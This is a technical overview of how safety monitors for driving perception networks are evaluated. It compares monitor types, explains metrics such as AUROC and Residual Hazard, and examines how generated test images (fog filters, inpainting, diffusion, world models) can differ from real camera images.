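# Generated and real camera images as test data for driving safety monitors

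## What a driving safety monitor does and how it is tested

Cars with automated driving functions use neural networks, programs that learn a task from labelled examples, to interpret their surroundings. A perception network identifies objects, lanes or road areas in camera images or, in some designs, computes steering values from them. Developers cannot list in advance all the ways such a network can fail, and it often assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. A safety monitor is a separate component that runs alongside the perception network and raises an alarm when the network's input or output seems unreliable.

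To test a monitor, engineers need images that should trigger an alarm. Dangerous scenes are rare and expensive to film, so many of these images come from renderers, image filters or generative models instead of a camera on a vehicle. The test results are useful only to the extent that they also hold for real camera images.

### From camera frame to fallback action

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of the whole chain from camera to brake. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car drives along a city road and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. Each camera frame goes to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, which draws a box around every pedestrian it finds. If a box overlaps a fixed zone in front of the car, the emergency brake stops the car. The monitor has two parts, and an alarm from either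 one also stops the car. The first part measures the contrast of each frame and raises an alarm when it drops below a set value, as it may in fog or behind a blurred lens. The second compares the boxes in consecutive frames and raises an alarm when a box appears suddenly.

Most monitors reduce their evidence about each image to one number, the monitor score. A higher score means the image is more suspicious. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds the alarm threshold, which engineers choose beforehand.

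There is less research on what the car does after an alarm. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), lists handing control to a human driver and emergency braking as the usual fallback actions. A handover is dangerous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and a sudden stop may be unsafe on a motorway. Milder responses, such as switching to a backup sensor or removing haze from the image, work only when the system can identify the fault. A false alarm can therefore set off a risky manoeuvre.

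### Kinds of monitor

Some monitors read only the input image. The simplest compute a few properties, such as brightness and contrast, and compare them with the range found in the perception network's training images. Others use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary road scenes rebuilds such scenes well, so a large difference between the original and the copy counts as suspicious. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) pass the image through a large pretrained vision model, which turns it into a list of 512 or more numbers, and fit a probability distribution to the lists from the training images. An image counts as suspicious if its list has low probability under that distribution. A safety team can build any of these monitors without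 access to the perception network, but the monitors therefore have no information about which unusual images the network handles well.

Activation monitors check the internal values that the network computes on its way to an answer. For example, a box monitor records the range of these values over the training images and raises an alarm when a new image produces a value outside that range. Such monitors are closer to the network's behaviour, but researchers have no settled rule for choosing which layer to monitor.

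Monitoring output confidence takes less computation because the network already assigns a probability to each possible label. A low top probability can trigger the alarm. Refinements such as ODIN and energy scores recompute this confidence to better separate familiar from unfamiliar images. All of these methods can miss errors when the network gives a wrong label high confidence.

Finally, engineers can write rules for the output. For example, a pedestrian should not repeatedly vanish and reappear between frames, and a detected car should have a plausible size for its position. Related designs compare the camera's result with that of another sensor, such as a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. These checks suit tasks that involve geometry and require expert work for each new application.

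*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the threat they address: leaving the specified operating conditions, unusual input, or failure of the network. The paper tries out this framework on a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It places every monitor that reads activations or outputs in the failure category, including many that their inventors presented as detectors of unusual images. An unusual activation can come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one, and the activation alone is not enough to tell which.

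### Unusual images and wrong answers

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data used to train the perception network. On the road, this happens in two main ways. The first is a covariate shift, in which familiar objects such as cars and pedestrians look different because they appear at night, in snow or through a dirty lens. The network still has a correct label for these objects and may well choose it. The second is an unknown object, such as a dog when the network has no category for dogs, so none of the network's labels is correct.

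Neither condition is the same as an error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small everyday photographs in steps. The network labelled 94% of the originals correctly, 80% after the first step, 55% after the second and 38% after the third. The errors can be counted, but the point at which the images become "unusual" is a matter of judgement. A monitor that rejects every image from the first step is right that the images are unusual, but the network labelled four out of five of them correctly. The opposite case, in which the network misreads an ordinary image, is more dangerous.

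The same researchers then simulated a perfect detector of unusual images, one that never mistakes a familiar image for an unfamiliar one. Even in the scenarios with unknown categories, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, and it did worse under covariate shift. The results of comparing six real monitors also depended on whether the monitors were scored on detecting unusual images or wrong answers.

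These experiments used small photographs, not road scenes, but a driving study found a similar result. Keser and colleagues took networks trained on German street scenes, ran them on images from India, and kept only the quarter of the images that their monitor scored as most familiar. For one network, the standard overlap score between predicted and true image regions rose from 43.6 to 49.4 out of 100. Familiarity therefore helps predict errors to some extent, though this gain of about six points required discarding three quarters of the images.

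### Counting misses and false alarms

The ten frames below, with invented numbers, show how the usual measures work. The hazard is dense fog and the alarm threshold is 0.5.

| Frame | Scene | Perception network | Monitor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | right | 0.10 |
| 2 | clear | right | 0.20 |
| 3 | clear | wrong | 0.30 |
| 4 | fog | right | 0.35 |
| 5 | clear | right | 0.40 |
| 6 | fog | wrong | 0.60 |
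| 7 | fog | wrong | 0.70 |
| 8 | clear | right | 0.75 |
| 9 | fog | right | 0.80 |
| 10 | fog | wrong | 0.90 |

With fog as the first target, frame 4 is a miss because it is foggy but its score stays below the threshold. Frame 8 is a false alarm. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are each one in five.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. For example, five foggy and five clear frames make 25 pairs of one foggy and one clear frame. If the foggy frame scores higher in 21 of them, the AUROC is 0.84.

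FPR95 is the share of normal images that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of hazards. With only five foggy frames, this means catching all of them, so the threshold has to drop below 0.35. Frames 5 and 8 then raise false alarms, and FPR95 is 0.40. However, Keser and colleagues, among others, use "FPR95" for the reverse quantity, the share of hazardous images that pass when the threshold lets 95% of normal images pass. In the table, that share is 0.60.

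If the target is instead the network's errors, frame 4 is no longer a miss, because the network made no error in the fog. Frame 3 becomes a miss, and frame 9 changes from a correct alarm to a false alarm. The AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.67, although the scores are the same.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin and colleagues proposed three measures that tie a monitor's alarms to their consequences. Let *f* be the perception network, *m* the monitor and *f\** an ideal network that is always right. For each test image *x*, a safety return *S* expresses how safe the situation is that follows from the system's answer, and a mission return *M* expresses how well the car gets on with its journey. Over *n* test images:

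$$\text{Safety Gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[S_{f,m}(x_i) - S_{f}(x_i)\right]$$

$$\text{Residual Hazard} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[S_{f^*}(x_i) - S_{f,m}(x_i)\right]$$

$$\text{Availability Cost} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[M_{f}(x_i) - M_{f,m}(x_i)\right]$$

Safety Gain is the danger the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the danger that remains, and Availability Cost is the driving lost because of the monitor. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the danger of the network without the monitor.

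In the simplest version, *S* is 0 when the network is wrong and no alarm sounds, and 1 otherwise. *M* is 0 when the network is right and an alarm sounds, and 1 otherwise. Each measure is then a count of frames divided by the total. In the table, the monitor catches three errors (frames 6, 7 and 10), so Safety Gain is 0.3. It misses one error (frame 3), so Residual Hazard is 0.1, and it rejects two correct answers (frames 8 and 9), so Availability Cost is 0.2. Dividing the Safety Gain by the network's error rate of 0.4 gives the share of errors caught, 75%.

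A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It has to bound the danger that remains in the car as built, with its one chosen threshold. Residual Hazard estimates this danger, whereas AUROC pools all thresholds, including those that nobody would use. To set the returns, engineers also have to write down what they assume about harm. For example, misreading a stop sign as a speed limit is worse than confusing two speed limits, and *S* can reflect this.

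The pedestrian example shows how much such assumptions matter. Guerin and colleagues first scored the monitor as a plain error detector over 53 simulated runs with twelve types of image fault. Its Safety Gain was 0.187, its Residual Hazard 0.060 and its Availability Cost 0.065. They then scored the same monitor by what happened to the car. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard were both 0.075, which means that the monitor prevented only half of the accidents. Availability Cost rose to 0.800 because a single alarm ended the drive.

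Unlike AUROC, the three measures depend on the mix of images in the test. Half the frames in the table are foggy. If only one in a hundred were foggy and the monitor behaved as before, Safety Gain would shrink from 0.3 to 0.006 while Availability Cost stayed at 0.2. Guerin and colleagues therefore require a test set that represents the conditions in which the car will drive. In practice, claiming that a test set is representative needs strong justification. A collection of generated hazards does not meet the requirement by itself.

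### Results from 2021 to 2026

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) tested one monitor of the input, one of the activations and one of the output on 79 datasets. They concluded that the three were no more accurate than a random monitor and found no statistically significant difference between them. However, on a correlation scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the input monitor scored 0.81 for traffic signs in heavy snow, but −0.28 for the same signs in heavy fog. Image transformations produced both the snow and the fog. The monitored network had about 100,000 parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so the benchmark is mainly of historical interest.

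Monitors have since become much better at detecting unusual images. The best monitor from Keser and colleagues (2025) reached an AUROC of 0.95 on real photographs of objects lying on the road and at least 0.99 on three sets of edited images. Seven older methods scored between 0.50 and 0.80 on the same real photographs.

Detection of errors has improved less. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, the detector made a mistake on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic images. Their three monitors together lowered the Residual Hazard to 0.105, at an Availability Cost of 0.311, which means they rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The box monitor alone caught 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images, which is more errors per rejected image. In the densest artificial fog, the detector made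 a mistake on 29% of the images, while the monitor for unusual input rejected 95% of the images. The dataset also contains real landing footage, which Dario and colleagues left out because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) uses real images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving scenes, to test monitors that predict from conditions such as weather, time of day and contrast whether an object detector will miss something. Of the five monitors compared, one that raised alarms at random had the highest Safety Gain, 0.20, with an Availability Cost of 0.24. The paper's own monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.018 and an Availability Cost of 0.014, both close to zero. Small differences between the monitors are not very reliable, because Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up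 to the same total for every monitor, but in these results the total varies from 0.40 to 0.47.

Some newer evaluations run entirely in simulation. *EvoEye* (2026) compares its monitor with three established ones in two scenarios, a car cutting in on a highway and an intersection without a protected turn. The simulated car runs its complete software from perception to control, so perception errors affect how it drives, as in the pedestrian example.

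### Why real hazardous images are scarce

Makers need evidence about a safety monitor when the car is nearly ready for the road, but by then the car seldom gets into danger. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) point out in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate accident rates as low as those required of self-driving cars. For their experiments they used an immature simulated car that crashed about once every one to three kilometres, which gave them plenty of events to count.

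Ordinary driving recordings contain few of the scenes needed to test a monitor. When Salvi and colleagues counted only the cases where the detector missed a car in the critical zone ahead, they found them in roughly half a percent of about 2,300 validation images, or around a dozen frames. Test teams also cannot stage dangerous scenes, such as driving at a child in fog, to check whether the alarm sounds. Ferreira and colleagues note in their survey that most researchers studying covariate shift have instead added artificial disturbances to existing images, and others have used simulators.

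### Three senses of transfer

A result on generated images transfers if it agrees with the result on real ones. The ranking of monitors, their error rates or the alarm threshold can transfer, but if one does, the others may not.

An engineer choosing between monitor designs needs only their ranking. Keser and colleagues compared monitors on real lost objects and on objects that a generative model had painted into street scenes. Their best monitor ranked first on both, but the order of the others changed sharply. GradNorm, which uses the gradients inside the perception network, was the best of the seven older methods on the real objects, with an AUROC of 0.80, and the worst on the painted ones, with 0.45. A ranking can therefore fail to carry over between two such test sets, but this comparison doesn't establish that the painting caused the change, because the images were not paired. The objects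 differed, and the real ones came from separate recordings.

A safety case needs error rates, which are harder to carry over from artificial to real conditions. With the threshold set to pass 95% of normal images, two versions of the best monitor accepted as normal almost none of the images with artificial rain but about a third of those with real rain. Keser and colleagues attribute this difference to the content of the images, because the artificial rain put drops on the lens while the real images showed only a wet environment. Artificial and real test images with the same label can therefore contain different hazards.

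A monitor's error rates also depend on the driving software it is paired with. Terrosi and colleagues kept a LiDAR-based monitor fixed while they trained the network that drove their simulated car. Between two training stages, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre, and the share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%. The improved network had stopped making the mistakes that the monitor was good at catching. In denser traffic, the monitored car crashed 18% more often with the improved network than with the earlier one. Error rates measured with an old version of the network may therefore be misleading for a new one, whether the test images are real or generated.

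The alarm threshold is the most sensitive of the three to a shift in scores. Suppose real camera images produced the same scores as in the table, but each 0.15 lower. The frames would keep the same order, so AUROC and FPR95 would not change. With the threshold still at 0.5, however, the monitor would miss two foggy frames out of five instead of one.

This problem does not arise in many evaluations. Guérin and colleagues gave each monitor that needed a threshold the value that best balanced the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that were justified. Engineers can calculate this only if they already have labelled examples of both errors and correct predictions. Threshold selection has since been studied in its own right, for example in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), an empirical study that judges monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions and accept correct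 ones. Keser and colleagues set their threshold using a few normal and a few unusual samples. If the unusual samples are generated, any change in their scores caused by the generation method will affect the threshold that the car uses.

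## How test images are generated and what each method changes

In a real camera image, light from the scene passes through the air and a lens to a sensor, and the camera turns the sensor's readings into pixels. Every generation method replaces at least part of this process with a calculation. A fog filter leaves most of the recorded picture in place, while a video generator may compute every pixel. The methods also differ in where the correct labels come from. A monitor test uses these labels to determine which alarms count as false.

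### Filters that add fog, rain or blur

A filter changes the pixel values of an existing photograph by a fixed rule. For fog, it also needs the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. The usual formula is

$$I' = I\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here *I* is the brightness of a pixel in the clear photograph, *I′* its brightness in fog, *A* the brightness of the fog itself, *d* the distance in metres and *β* the density of the fog. The value *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The rest of the pixel's brightness in fog comes from daylight that the fog scatters.

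Suppose *β* is 0.03 per metre, which limits visibility to about 100 metres, and *A* is 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. Two dark cars both have a brightness of 50 in the clear photograph. One is 10 metres away and the other 100 metres.

- **Near car:** *t* = e^(−0.3) ≈ 0.74, so *I′* ≈ 50 × 0.74 + 200 × 0.26 = 89.
- **Far car:** *t* = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05, so *I′* ≈ 50 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.95 ≈ 193.

The near car looks greyer, and the far one is almost the colour of the fog. A white van with a brightness of 220 would come out at 215 at 10 metres and 201 at 100 metres. The difference between car and van shrinks from 170 grey levels in the clear picture to 126 at 10 metres and 8 at 100 metres.

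The filter doesn't move anything in the photograph, so the original labels remain valid. But a distant car keeps its label even when the filter has made it impossible to see, so testers have to decide whether missing it still counts as an error.

Errors in the distances are a common problem, because the distances come from a LiDAR, a pair of cameras or a neural network that estimates depth, and all of these make mistakes at the edges of objects. If the estimate for the far car were 50 metres instead of 100, its brightness would be 167 instead of 193, and it would stand out as a dark patch. The formula also assumes even fog and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, including the sharp shadows of a sunny day.

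The filter also makes a less visible error with camera noise, the small random variation that a sensor adds to each pixel. It multiplies this noise by *t* along with the rest of the original image, so noise of 4 grey levels shrinks to 0.2 at the far car. In real fog, the sensor adds its noise after the light has passed through the fog, so the distant part of a real foggy image is grainier than the filtered version.

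Blur filters replace each pixel with an average of its neighbours, which also smooths away noise. Rain filters draw streaks or drops over the picture but usually leave the road looking dry. Keser and colleagues found this kind of mismatch between artificial and real rain.

### Objects painted into a photograph

Testers use inpainting to make changes that filters cannot, such as putting a pedestrian on an empty road. A generative model fills a chosen region of a photograph so that it fits the surroundings.

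*SAFEGEN* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses inpainting to test driving systems built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. The method starts with an uneventful recorded drive. A vision-language model selects a frame in which somebody could plausibly step into the road, for example from behind an obstacle, and describes that person. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws the pedestrian. The software then cuts out the figure, scales it using the camera's known optics, and places it on flat ground where the estimated time to collision is shortest. Several rounds of inpainting adjust light, shadows and colour.

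The result is one edited photograph. To turn it into a video, a second generative model creates all the frames between the first frame, which comes from a real recording, and the edited last one. Liu and colleagues produced 850 such clips, each with 81 frames, at 1280×720 pixels and 10 frames per second.

When a tester inpaints an object such as a pedestrian into a photograph, the old labels still apply to everything the object doesn't cover, and the object's own label comes from its placement. If the distance estimate is wrong, the pedestrian will be the wrong size for the labelled position. Many inpainting models also compress and rebuild the whole picture, which slightly alters pixels far from the new object unless the tester copies the original pixels back.

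A related method rebuilds the recorded scene in three dimensions before adding anything. In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned photographs from six cameras into a cloud of soft coloured blobs, known as 3D Gaussians. They then added a model of a vehicle on a collision course and computed what each camera would have recorded. The labels come from the known 3D boxes of the recorded traffic and the chosen path of the new vehicle.

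The rebuilt images match the photographs well from the recorded camera positions, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 34.05 decibels, or a typical error of about 5 grey levels out of 255. From new positions, the ratio falls to 23.12 decibels, or about 18 grey levels. Xie and colleagues also pass some frames through a diffusion network that blends the new vehicle into the scene. To save computing time, they do this only for frames that the vehicle visibly changes and for neighbouring frames. The frames that show the hazard have therefore gone through an extra network that many of the harmless frames have not.

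### Rendered frames translated into photographic style

Image translation makes a frame from a driving simulator look like a photograph. Many translators are generative adversarial networks (GANs). *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 91 studies, describes a GAN as two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. In translation, the generator learns to change a rendered frame so that the discriminator classifies it as a photograph.

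This training does not require a photograph of the same scene, which rarely exists. The CycleGAN design adds a second generator that turns the result back into a rendered frame. The training penalises any difference between this frame and the original, which discourages the first generator from moving or removing objects.

The simulator's labels are exact for the rendered frame, but the translator can make them wrong. For example, if the real photographs show trees along most streets and the simulated city has few, the generator can fool the discriminator more easily by painting trees where the simulator had put sky or buildings. In video, a translator that processes each frame separately can also make surfaces flicker. The camera noise in the output imitates the noise in the training photographs.

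### Diffusion guided by a label map

A label map is a picture in which the colour of each pixel stands for a class such as road, car or pedestrian. A diffusion model can generate a photographic image from it. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, documents such a model in detail. It generates video and uses coloured boxes instead of complete label maps, but the principle is the same:

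1. An encoder compresses each training image. A picture of 512×320 pixels has about 490,000 colour values, and the encoder turns them into 10,240 numbers. Each group of four numbers stands for a patch of 8×8 pixels.
2. The training software adds random noise to these numbers. If *z* is the compressed image, *ε* the noise and *σ* its strength, the network receives *z* + *σε* and learns to recover *z*.
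3. An additional network, called a ControlNet, reads the map that belongs to the image and passes its output to the main network. The map says where things are, so using it helps to recover the image.
4. To generate a new image, the software starts from pure noise and a map chosen by the tester. The network estimates the clean image, the software removes part of the noise, and the process repeats. The Wisconsin model takes 30 such steps.
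5. At each step, the software can strengthen the influence of the map. It computes one estimate with the map and one without, and multiplies the difference between them by a factor greater than 1.
6. A decoder turns the finished numbers back into pixels.

A tester can generate an image from a label map and then use the map as the image's label. Loiseau and colleagues, for example, tested segmentation networks on images that Stable Diffusion generated from label maps.

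The map makes some images more likely than others, but no step compares the finished image with the map, so the two may not match. Mismatches are especially likely for small objects. A distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide and 16 pixels high occupies only two of the compressed patches. Training also averages the error over the whole picture, so a missing pedestrian adds very little to the error compared with a badly drawn road. The Wisconsin researchers gave the boxed regions extra weight in training for this reason. If the map shows something that was rare in the training images, such as a person lying on a motorway, the network may draw something more common instead.

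The study measured such disagreement by moving the boxes of road users sideways and checking where an object detector found the road users in the generated video. Vehicles followed their boxes closely, with a slope of 0.96 between prescribed and actual displacement. For pedestrians the slope was 0.84, so moving a box by 100 pixels moved the pedestrian by only about 84. If a tester used the boxes as labels, the labels for these pedestrians would be slightly misplaced.

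### Images generated from text

A text prompt gives the tester even less control over the layout. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates test images from written safety requirements. One requirement, derived from the Virginia driving code, is that the driving network must not accelerate if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres. The "if" clause becomes the prompt, and the rest of the requirement specifies what the network may do. The objects in the image therefore do not need labels, but the test is valid only if the image meets the condition.

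The first images came from Flux, a large image generator, prompted without further training. They seemed to meet the condition, but some showed cars facing the wrong way for their lane, and the camera's height and angle varied between images. The driving network had been trained on images from one fixed camera, so the different viewpoint could have caused a failure on such an image.

For each requirement, Mozumder and colleagues then selected the training images that met it and fine-tuned Flux on them. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. This took about 80 minutes per requirement on one graphics processor. The fine-tuned model's images had the right viewpoint and resembled the training images much more closely. For the 10-metre requirement, KID, a realism score on which lower is better, improved from 0.149 to 0.036. However,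 the training images were 900×256-pixel renderings from the simulator CARLA, so the score measures similarity to rendered images, not to real camera images.

The match between images and requirements was measured by training a separate classifier for each term, such as "in the same lane", and combining the classifiers' answers. For rendered images known to meet the conditions, the classifiers confirmed the match in 94.8% of cases. For the generated driving images, the match rate ranged from 65% to 97% across requirements and averaged 82.3%.

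The classifiers make mistakes too. Images taken from the leftmost lane had the lowest match, but when the researchers looked at four rejected images, three clearly showed the correct lane. The classifiers also accepted images they should have rejected. Under another requirement, the network must accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. The network failed about 11% of these tests, but the researchers inspected 30 of the failures and found that every image showed a vehicle that was too close, so the network had been right not to accelerate.

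Flux had not learned to distinguish 10 metres from somewhat larger distances. The researchers removed all images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead from the fine-tuning data, and failures dropped to one in 1,000. The change removed the faulty tests, but probably also many of the borderline scenes in which a driving network has to judge distance.

### Fully rendered scenes

In a simulator such as CARLA, the tester chooses a virtual town, the traffic, the weather and the camera position. The software then calculates the colour of each pixel from the shapes, materials and lights in the scene, without using a photograph of it. It can also output the class and distance of whatever each pixel shows.

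These labels are exact. A tester can also render the same scene again with only one thing changed, such as fog density, and compare a monitor's scores with and without the hazard. The distances are exact too, which removes one source of error from the fog formula.

The weakness of rendered images is their appearance. Liu and colleagues list artificial textures, simplified sensor effects and a limited set of manoeuvres as the main shortcomings of simulators. *BoschDreams-7V* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds differences in lighting and sensor noise. Both groups were promoting generative alternatives, but the noise problem follows from how rendering works. A basic renderer produces a clean image, so noise, lens distortion and glare appear only if someone has programmed them. A simulator's exact labels can also include objects that are unrecognisable in the image, such as a pedestrian who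 is completely hidden by fog or only two pixels high.

### Video generators and world models

A driving world model is a generative model that predicts what a car's cameras will record next, given earlier frames and the car's movement. If the car brakes, the predicted frames show the view changing more slowly. Testers can therefore run a complete driving system in a loop with the model, as they would with a simulator.

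Such models differ in what they need as input. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model from the British company Wayve that can create a scene from scratch, continue a recorded one or repaint part of it. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many, and that Wayve intends it for evaluating driving systems. The model in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) starts from one camera image, a text about weather and lighting, and a simple drawing of lanes and boxes. A conventional simulator updates this drawing after every action of the car, and the model turns it into photographic frames. The drawing also supplies the labels, which may not match the frames, as with still images.

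Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general video model from Google DeepMind, and uses it to generate matching camera and LiDAR data. The Decoder noted in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Genie 3 now has a successor, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*.

These figures come from the developers' own papers, including *OmniDrive* (2026), which describes a model for six cameras. Speed is the rate at which the computer produces frames, which can differ from the finished video's frame rate.

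| Model | Cameras | Frame size | Speed | Limits and requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDreams | 1 | 1280×704 | 68 frames per second | needs a map and the paths of other road users in advance |
| OmniDrive | 6 | 1280×880 | 9.6 seconds per clip | up to 32 frames; tied to the camera layout of one dataset |
| BoschDreams, fast version | 7 | 832×480 | 10.85 frames per second per camera | heavy tyre spray, glare on wet roads and collisions between several vehicles |
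| BoschDreams, sharp version | 7 | 1280×704 | 2.03 frames per second per camera | the same, and too slow for real time |
| Wisconsin model | 1 | 512×320 | 23 seconds per clip | 25 frames; front camera only |

Other current models produce smaller images. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (2026) generates images of 800×448 pixels and compares its model with UniMLVG, which works at 448×256. Comparisons between models can reduce the resolution further. *DriveOddsBench* (2026) scales all videos to 512×288 before measuring them, although some of the tested models generate larger ones. Vista generates 1024×576 pixels at 10 frames per second, and DriveLaW generates 1280×704 at 8.

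Generated video can have steadier exposure than real video. When a real car passes under a bridge, its camera adjusts the exposure and the picture suddenly becomes brighter or darker. Jiang and colleagues' generated videos scored 0.90 for steady exposure, against 0.76 for the real recordings. A monitor that raises an alarm at sudden changes in brightness would probably give fewer false alarms on such videos than on the road. The generated videos were less accurate in their motion. When software reconstructed the car's path from the sharper version of the generated video, it was off by 4.90 metres on average, compared with 3.08 metres for real video.

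For safety tests, the more serious problem is that the hazard may be missing from the generated video. Driving datasets contain almost no collisions, so most world models have been trained on hardly any. The Wisconsin study calls this survivorship bias, because nearly all the dangerous situations in the recordings ended well. For each of 100 real accident videos, the study gave each model one frame from about half a second before the impact and the car's actual path. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and another model, GEM, in 12%. In the other generated videos, the car left its given path, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, or the other vehicle swerved or vanished.

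The researchers trained their own model on videos of accidents and normal driving, and it showed the collision in 86% of cases. Part of this advantage may arise because the training and test videos came from the same accident collection. However, the model showed a false collision in only 8% of harmless clips from that collection, so it had not simply learned to associate this kind of footage with crashes.

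They also tested the models on real camera images from a research van in Wisconsin. A dummy pedestrian on a cart crossed the van's path in six trials, and they used each model's predicted videos to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, they chose to brake in 30% of cases using Vista's videos and in all cases using the new model's. Before the crossing, Vista's videos led to the right choice every time and the new model's in 90% of cases. Each percentage is based on only 30 decisions, from five frames per trial in each phase.

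The researchers cropped the van's images to 1600×900 pixels and then scaled them to 512×320 before giving them to the new model. The scaling leaves about 11% of the cropped image's pixels and makes every object 10% narrower relative to its height. This can affect a monitor's score even for real images.

Forcing a collision through the input can make generated videos look less natural. In *SafeMVDrive*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) guided a multi-camera video generator with paths that ended in a crash. The score for how natural the videos looked fell from 0.633 for ordinary driving to 0.207. They therefore changed the paths so that the car narrowly avoided the crash, and the score recovered to 0.560. The resulting videos suit tests of near misses, but they contain no collisions.

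If the other car vanishes in a generated clip labelled "collision", a monitor that stays silent would be scored as missing a hazard that the clip never showed. The Wisconsin researchers avoided this by watching every generated clip and labelling the outcome by hand, without knowing which model had produced it.

### What each method preserves

| Method | Geometry | Camera noise | Labels | Motion |
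|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | unchanged | partly preserved; fog and blur weaken it | unchanged, even for objects that are no longer visible | unchanged, if the effect is consistent between frames |
| Painted object | unchanged except for the new object, whose size depends on estimated distance | preserved outside the edited area if the original pixels are restored | original labels plus the position of the new object | computed for the new object, and often for the whole clip |
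| Rebuilt 3D scene | close to the photograph at recorded viewpoints, less accurate elsewhere | not preserved | recorded boxes plus the path of the new vehicle | recorded traffic plus a computed path |
| Translated rendering | mostly that of the rendered frame | imitated | from the simulator; can become wrong | from the simulator; can flicker |
| Diffusion from a label map | approximate, least reliable for small objects | imitated | from the map; need checking | none in a still image |
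| Diffusion from text | free within the prompt; distances unreliable | imitated | only what the prompt states; need checking | none in a still image |
| Full rendering | exact for the virtual scene | absent unless simulated | exact | set by the simulator |
| World model | approximate, and can differ between cameras | imitated; exposure can be too steady | from the supplied map and boxes, or by hand | plausible in routine driving; collisions often missing |

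## Why a monitor may react to the generator and not to the hazard

Many test sets combine real recordings of normal driving with generated images of hazards. Unlike the normal images, every hazardous image in such a set both shows a hazard and comes from a generator. If the hazard is fog, for example, a monitor that gives a high score may be reacting to the fog or to the way the software generated it. The test results cannot separate these two possible causes because they always occur together, a problem statisticians call a confound.

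### A worked example

Suppose a monitor's scores on real images without a hazard follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A hazard raises the mean score by 0.5, the use of a generator raises it by 1.5, and neither changes the spread. The mean score is then 2.0 for generated images with a hazard and 0.5 for real images with a hazard.

For two such bell curves whose means lie a distance *d* apart,

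$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two scores that both vary. The alarm threshold is 1.645, which 5% of real normal images exceed.

| | Generated hazards (test) | Real hazards (road) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* from real normal images | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.92 | Φ(0.5/√2) ≈ 0.64 |
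| Hazards caught at 5% false alarms | 64% | 13% |

The monitor looks useful in the test but would miss about seven out of eight hazards on the road. More generated images would make the 0.92 figure more precise but no closer to 0.64. Even a monitor whose score did not depend on the hazard would reach an AUROC of 0.86 in this test.

The confound can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second monitor's score rises by 1.0 for the hazard and does not change with the generator. Its AUROC is 0.76 both in the test and on the road. The test ranks it below the first monitor, although the second monitor is better on the road.

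A generator can also lower the score, for example because its images are smoother than photographs. If the hazard adds 1.5 and the generator subtracts 1.0, the monitor has an AUROC of 0.64 in the test and catches 13% of the hazards. On real hazards, it would have an AUROC of 0.86 and catch 44%. The test understates the monitor's performance, and a team might reject a design that works.

### Pasted objects in an early benchmark

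*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) tests methods that score each pixel of a street photograph for belonging to an unknown object. It uses photographs with objects such as animals and furniture pasted in, and also includes a set with real objects on real roads, partly to expose methods that "detect image inpainting instead of anomalies".

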